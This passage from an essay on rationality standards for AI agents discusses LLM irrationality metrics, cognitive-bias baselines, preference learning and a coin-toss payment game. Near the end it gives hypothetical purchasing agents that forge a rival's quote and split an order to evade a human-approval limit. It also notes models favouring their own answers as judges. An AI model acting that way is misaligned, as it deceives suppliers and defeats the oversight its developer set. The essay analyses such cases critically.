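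Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to separate having the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones. They define a model's irrationality as the difference between the expected utility of ideal responses and that of the responses it actually gives:

irrationality = E[U(ideal response)] − E[U(actual response)].

For mathematics and programming, an ideal response is a correct one and has a utility of 1. For conversation, Qian and He use the answers of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for ideal ones. A judge compares each answer with one that people preferred, and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge is the model being tested in one version of the test and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the other. The table gives the measured irrationality on two sets of conversational requests, UltraFeedback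 and AlpacaEval.

| Model | UltraFeedback, judging itself | UltraFeedback, outside judge | AlpacaEval, judging itself | AlpacaEval, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.221 | 0.122 | 0.402 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.133 | 0.361 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.068 | 0.215 | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.069 | 0.122 | −0.002 | 0.079 |

Every model was rated more rational when it judged its own answers than when DeepSeek judged them. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers, which is a good reason not to let an agent evaluate itself. A radical subjectivist might reply that the models' answers fit their own standards better than they fit DeepSeek's. The outside judge may also not be neutral, since it comes from the same developer as the model that supplied the "ideal" answers. It isn't possible to tell from these ratings how much of the difference comes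 from each source.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's measured irrationality was 0.042 on school-level problems but 0.885 on difficult competition problems. It seems wrong to conclude that the model became irrational when the questions got harder. Gilboa's chess players are not irrational for failing to find perfect play, and a model that can't solve a problem may likewise lack ability rather than rationality.

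One of their experiments helps to separate slips from settled mistakes. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each problem several times and gave its most common answer, its measured irrationality on one set of mathematics problems fell from 0.451 with two attempts to 0.212 with 32. Taking the most common answer is close to Broome's test for a steady disposition. Many of the errors apparently departed from the model's usual answer, so they count as mistakes by its own standard too. The errors that remained after 32 attempts were mostly ones the model would keep making.

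### Biases that may not be biases

Many other tests check for biases that psychologists have found in people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight of these biases and found behaviour that matched them in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. *CogBias* (2026) defines a model's biases as systematic departures from a "ground-truth" baseline. The results depend on whether the baseline is right, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that researchers have sometimes chosen the wrong one.

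The clearest example in Thorstad's paper *Cognitive bias in large language models* is a study by Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng. They trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs under five labels, four for different kinds of statement about an interaction and one for no interaction. In the data, 85.2% of the pairs did not interact. Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and had the model sort the descriptions again. They reasoned that an unbiased model would have no information for choosing between the labels, so it would choose each one 20% of the time. After training on the full set of examples, the model chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, which they counted as a bias of 52 percentage points.

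Thorstad replies that the model did have relevant evidence, since it had learned that most pairs of drugs don't interact. Someone who knows only this about a pair should be about 85% confident that the two drugs don't interact. Measured against that baseline, the model relied on its training too little, by about 13 percentage points. The 20% baseline also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the researchers had combined the four labels for interactions into one, an "unbiased" model would have chosen "no interaction" half the time.

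Another example uses four cards that show an ace, a king, a two and a seven. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Logically, they should turn over the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people do this, and many choose the ace and the two. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that choosing the ace and the two is sensible if people are trying to find out whether aces and twos tend to go together. If both are rare, those two cards are the most informative ones to turn over.

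The language model Chinchilla also tended to choose the same two cards, and in many versions of the task it made the logically correct choice at most 20% of the time. After training that rewarded correct logic, it did much better. Thorstad takes this as evidence that the model could learn the logical reading of the task and had not been using it before. Those who accept Oaksford and Chater's defence of people should be at least as willing to accept it for the model. However, the model might have copied a common human answer from its training data without trying to find anything out. In that case, the defence would show that the answer was good, but not that the model had reasoned well.

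In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) concedes that language models show a real and undesirable framing effect. In a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, people choose different programmes depending on whether the description mentions how many will be saved or how many will die. Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller found the same pattern in language models.

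These defences don't support radical subjectivism, because Thorstad replaces one external standard with another that seems better justified and doesn't ask what standard GPT-3 or Chinchilla has. Thorstad counts something as a bias in a model if it would be a bias in a person, to avoid deciding whether norms apply to language models at all. Thorstad acknowledges that this would be a mistake if models were subject to very different norms from people, but points out that there would then be little reason to look for human biases in them. Radical subjectivists think norms can differ this much even between two people, so on their view a test for human biases is informative only about agents whose own standards condemn those biases.

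Some strange outputs may also not come from any standard. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares the puzzle to one social scientists face when they study unfamiliar cultures, and recommends their pragmatic and pluralist methods for deciding when to stop looking for a rational explanation. If an agent orders 10,000 bolts because a corrupted file changed the quantity, an engineer should repair the file and need not work out whether the order was rational.

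### Preferences, roles and reasons

Judging an agent by what its buyer wants is attractive because the agent is supposed to work for the buyer. But this standard assumes that we know what the buyer wants and that the agent should do it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions both assumptions.

Developers often try to learn people's preferences from their choices. A common method assumes that people choose better options more often, but make random mistakes:

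P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where P(c) is the probability of making choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If β is 2 and one of two options is better by one unit, the person will pick it about 88% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are often systematic. Suppose the buyer always rejects contracts whose descriptions mention a possible loss, but accepts the same contracts when the descriptions mention a possible saving. A program that assumes mistakes are random may conclude that the buyer dislikes those contracts and start avoiding them on the buyer's behalf. As in the problem of identifying an agent's own standard, the buyer's choices alone don't show whether the rejections are a mistake or a preference, but here the program can ask the buyer.

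They also argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It isn't sufficient because the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable, and it isn't necessary because an agent can be useful without a single ranking of everything. A purchasing agent might rank both bolt suppliers and couriers consistently, but have no preference about how much delivery delay to accept for cheaper bolts, and leave that decision to the buyer.

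Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role rather than satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. Evaluators could then also judge an agent by these standards. For purchasing agents, they might include disclosing commissions and refusing stolen goods. An agent that bought stolen parts to reduce the buyer's costs would follow the buyer's instruction but violate the standards of its role. The main difficulty is agreeing on such standards, particularly for a general assistant that takes on many roles.

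This proposal is compatible with radical subjectivism, since it concerns what we should build and not what makes an act rational. By contrast, Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to reason about which ends are worth having and to respond to the reasons for adopting them. On their view, a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. A radical subjectivist can't accept their proposal as it stands.

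Wright and Sparks start from Russell's criticism of machines that pursue fixed objectives. Like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, we may fail to say exactly what we want and be horrified by the result. Russell proposes machines that try to learn our objectives and remain uncertain about them. Such a machine has an incentive to ask before it acts and to let us switch it off. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement, but point out that what people want is sometimes bad. They also think Russell doesn't explain why uncertainty matters or what the machine should be uncertain about. If its task is to respond to good reasons, it should be uncertain because our ends might not be good.

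A radical subjectivist would say that the machine with pointless ends can be rational if its own standard permits what it does. We can agree that the machine is not worth building without settling whether it is rational. The practical question is who decides which ends are good. A machine that assessed ends for itself could refuse to help with a cruel plan, but it could also override a harmless wish because it had misjudged what was valuable. Uncertainty protects us by giving the machine a reason to ask us, whether it is trying to discover our preferences or the reasons for having better ones, but that reason weakens as the machine becomes confident of its own judgement.

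### When the designer and the program disagree

Even when a program's only aim is its designer's profit, it may be unclear whose standard it should meet. Suppose a programmer enters a program in a game whose host can read the program's code. The host tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the host runs the program, shows it the coin and asks it for $100. If it lands tails, the host doesn't run the program, but pays the programmer $1,000 if the code shows that the program would have handed over the $100 on heads.

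Before the toss, a program that will pay on heads has an expected value to the programmer of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and one that will refuse has an expected value of $0. The programmer should therefore have written "pay $100 on heads", but was in a hurry and wrote a general reasoner told to make as much money as possible. The host now starts the program and shows it that the coin landed heads.

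Given what the program now knows, paying loses $100. It has never been uncertain about the coin, since it didn't exist until the coin had landed. It can work out what someone should have believed before the toss, but it never held those beliefs. But it exists to serve the programmer's purpose, and a program that paid would have served that purpose better. It could treat the general instruction as an oversight and act as the programmer should have told it to.

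The instruction "Make as much money as possible" is ambiguous, since it could mean choosing the best act given what the program has learned or the best policy from the programmer's earlier position. Some people find it obvious that one should use everything one knows, while others find it equally obvious that one should follow the policy one would have chosen in advance.

For a radical subjectivist, the answer depends on which kind of maximising is part of the program's own standard. If the program has no settled disposition either way, there may be no answer. Appealing to the programmer's wishes is of limited help, because they can change too. Before the toss, the programmer wants a program that pays, but after hearing that the coin landed heads, a programmer who cares only about money would rather keep the $100.

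An evaluator should therefore specify the time as well as the person. The evaluator could consistently give the code a low score as a design and still count the refusal as rational given the information the program had. A developer who wants the program to pay should write that policy into the specification rather than rely on a general instruction to be rational.

### Why rational does not mean safe or predictable

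An agent that is rational by its own standard can still be dangerous, because the standard itself can be dangerous. Suppose the purchasing agent's standard is to get the lowest price by any means, and it forges a quote from a rival supplier to win a discount. By that standard it has made no mistake, and better reasoning would make its forgeries more convincing.

Such an agent can also be hard to predict. Evaluators may not know its standard, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they may be unable to infer it from the agent's behaviour alone. Even a known standard, such as "Use any supplier that seems interesting", may leave almost every option open. An agent with a strict standard can still change its behaviour abruptly when its beliefs change. Requiring the agent to maximise expected utility would not solve this problem, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that we can predict little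 about what an AI system will do from expected utility theory alone.

An irrational agent can be safe and predictable. For example, an agent might try to minimise expected cost but always add sales tax twice to the variable price. It would fail by its own standard, but the buyer could easily anticipate the error and correct for it.

A developer can therefore set requirements that don't depend on what is rational for the agent. Suppose the developer forbids any purchase over $5,000 without a person's approval, and the agent splits a $9,000 order in two to avoid asking. This may have been rational by the agent's own standard, but the developer can still call it a breach, switch the agent off and compensate the buyer. Similarly, the police can fine a driver for speeding without showing that it was irrational to hurry, because the speed limit exists to protect other people and applies even to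 drivers whose own standards favour speed.

Radical subjectivism would leave us able to object to what a machine did. We could not call the machine irrational, but we could still call it dishonest, dangerous or in breach of its instructions. Williams made the same point about a husband who treats his wife badly.

Whether a breach was irrational by the agent's own standard still affects the remedy. If the agent accepted the $5,000 limit but added up the order wrongly, the developer can give it a calculator or have it check its total. If it understood the limit and split the order because its standard favoured speed, more checking will not help. The developer has to retrain the agent or build the limit into the payment system, which can add up orders to the same supplier and block payment whether or not the agent accepts the limit.
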